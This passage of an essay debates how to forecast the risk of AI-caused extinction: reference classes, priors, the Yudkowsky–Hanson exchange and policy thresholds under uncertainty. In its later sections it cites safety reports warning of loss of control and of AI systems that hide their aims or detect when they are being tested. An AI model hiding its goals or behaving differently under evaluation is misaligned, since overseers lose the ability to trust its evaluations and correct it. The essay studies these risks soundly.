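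Alexander also answers the complaint that a precise number implies precise knowledge. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone knows is biased without knowing which way. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and how much evidence supports it is a separate question.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander, and object only to using unreliable probabilities in policy. But they used one themselves when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist for putting the risk of AI doom at only 15%. They replied that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%, a much more informative answer than "low".

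Alexander's evidence that such numbers are accurate is less relevant to AI. He cites Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, whose 17% predictions come true about 17% of the time. We know this because we learned the outcomes of the events they forecast. A 17% forecast of extinction would express their belief just as clearly, but their record would not show that it was accurate.

Some people may not have a stable belief to report. In the public survey whose answers changed so much with the format, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI was close to the experts' when given as a percentage and far below the superforecasters' when given as odds.

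### What to assume when no class fits

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander argues against treating the lack of a reference class as a reason not to worry. He is responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the results of a radical new technology, that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, and that we should go ahead. Alexander replies that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, we would have no base rate for that either, but we wouldn't conclude that it was safe.

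Alexander then offers two reference classes that give opposite estimates. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times, by his count, a human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent species that wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second count, like the 100% figure for other human species, is right only if the newer species caused every disappearance.

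He also rejects listing a hundred things the aliens might do and giving each a 1% chance, because the answer would depend on how finely someone divided the list. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a further difficulty with AI, which is that people may not even be able to list the possible events. Under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the events but can't assign them probabilities.

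Alexander says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance. This rule has the same weakness as the list of a hundred scenarios. A person who knew nothing about AI, nuclear weapons or engineered diseases would have to give each a 50% chance of being the thing that ends humanity, for an impossible total of 150%. For AI, Alexander starts low because most technologies don't destroy the world, then goes higher because he thinks AI is more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts. In 2023, he settled on 33%. His starting point is a base rate, but most of the 33% comes from his arguments about AI.

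People who are afraid of seeming overconfident can also guess too high. Someone can know very little about an event and still have good reason to think it very unlikely. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a huge eruption in the next 50 years, because anything lower would seem arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower.

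In a 2005 mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant suggested using past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events as a reference class and counting how many came true. Another replied that if a class isn't obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view. The count would at least measure how far to trust people who make such predictions, but religious prophecies would cause the same problem for it as they do for a list of failed apocalypses.

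If no class fits, the forecaster has no default and must argue for any starting probability, whether it is zero, 5% or 50%. Beard and colleagues point out that the choice of prior matters more than usual for existential risks, because there is so little later evidence to correct a bad one.

### Critics who think the risk is high

Some people who are very worried about AI also distrust the reference classes used to forecast its risk. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that base rates work well for homework. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, which they said was usual for them. Someone predicting when the next essay will be finished can safely rely on that base rate and ignore the student's reasons why this time will be different.

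Yudkowsky compares forecasting cases like homework with drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar draws. The new case resembles the past cases as much as they resemble one another, and the same forces probably produced all of them. He thinks that people who apply the outside view to AI rely on its success in cases like homework, then use it to dismiss further arguments.

Yudkowsky objected mainly to Robin Hanson's comparison of AI with past jumps in growth. By Hanson's figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, the number of farmers doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated to a next stage in which the economy doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky found this interesting, but saw no reason to think four such different events made other arguments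 about AI irrelevant.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on those other arguments and was not trying to end the discussion. He saw a continuum between outside views, which rely on features that are easy to observe and have proved useful before, and inside views, which need longer chains of inference from less familiar concepts, such as "self-improving" AI. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually try to shut down debate.

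Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the proposed classes are too different from AI, but they disagree about what should replace them. Yudkowsky turns to causal reasoning, while Narayanan and Kapoor think causal reasoning without a tested theory is little better than speculation. Yudkowsky says causal reasoning supports only weak, vague predictions. That is reasonable, but a vague prediction is a poor basis for a probability close to either zero or 100%.

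Daniel Kokotajlo, who had compared AI to the conquistadors, later objected to the term "outside view". *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, says that the term originally meant forecasting from a reference class. Kokotajlo had since heard people use it for extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, correcting for bias, deferring to experts, trusting a gut feeling about what is likely, and rejecting ideas that sound like science fiction. By his rough estimate, only 20% of uses involved a reference class.

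Kokotajlo thinks other methods called the "outside view" get credit that only reference classes have earned. A person who finds AI risk too strange to believe can call that reaction the outside view and seem to be supported by evidence from forecasting tournaments. Kokotajlo thinks each method is sometimes useful, and only asks people to name the one they are using.

Kokotajlo also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can have fewer cases and weaker similarities. By this standard, most of the classes proposed for AI are analogies. So is the comparison in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which groups AI with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it like a separate species. They may be right, but classifying AI as a normal technology needs as much defence as classifying it as a new species.

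### Deciding without a reliable number

The view that governments shouldn't use these probabilities is hard to apply consistently, because every decision about a risk implies something about how likely it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. Suppose a restriction on AI costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs 1,000. If the chance of disaster is *p*, the expected benefit is

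0.5 × *p* × 1,000 = 500*p*

The restriction is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.2%. A government that decides against it is acting as if *p* were lower, even if no official writes down a number. With these invented costs, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% would both justify the restriction, and 0.015% would not. The government only needs to know whether *p* is above the threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of the formula because some people treat the loss from extinction as almost unlimited, counting all the future lives it would prevent. The threshold then falls almost to zero, and nearly any cost seems justified, as in Pascal's wager. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the formula does not provide an agreed value for humanity's future, so people who agree on the probability could still disagree about the policy.

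Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. This objection seems right. Policies that are useful anyway and have few drawbacks are easy to support at any estimate, but the difficult decisions are about policies with serious drawbacks, which are worthwhile only if the risk is high enough.

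*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* puts the burden of proof on those who oppose precautions. It argues that precautions and urgent research are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, we will develop a technology we can't be confident of surviving. This argument needs a probability only for the first of the three stages; for the other two, a lack of confidence that humanity would be safe is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead ask those who want restrictions to show that the danger is real, and no base rate can settle which side should have to prove its case.

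Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the likelihood of losing control particularly contested, and warns that if progress is very fast and AI systems often hide their aims, waiting until the danger is clear might leave too little time to prepare. It adds that governments have to consider the cost of preparing for something that may never happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found more evidence of AI systems that can tell when someone is testing them, but still not enough to determine how today's abilities would lead to a loss of control.

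People with very different forecasts can still agree on some measures. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) supports keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, requiring developers to be open about their work, and having independent auditors check it. These measures would be useful against ordinary software failures as well as an AI takeover.

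By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more emphasis on how much change AI could bring. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that people and organisations will adapt slowly and that this will set the pace of change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found safe ways to shorten them.

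They want a broad set of defences centred on a more resilient society, with getting AI systems to pursue the right goals as only one part. This approach resembles the 2024 advice to choose policies that work across a range of risks, and it doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction.

Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could bring superintelligence sooner, and they are testing for it directly. They gave AI agents open-ended research projects and asked experts to review the resulting papers. The reviewers clearly rejected the first papers, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.
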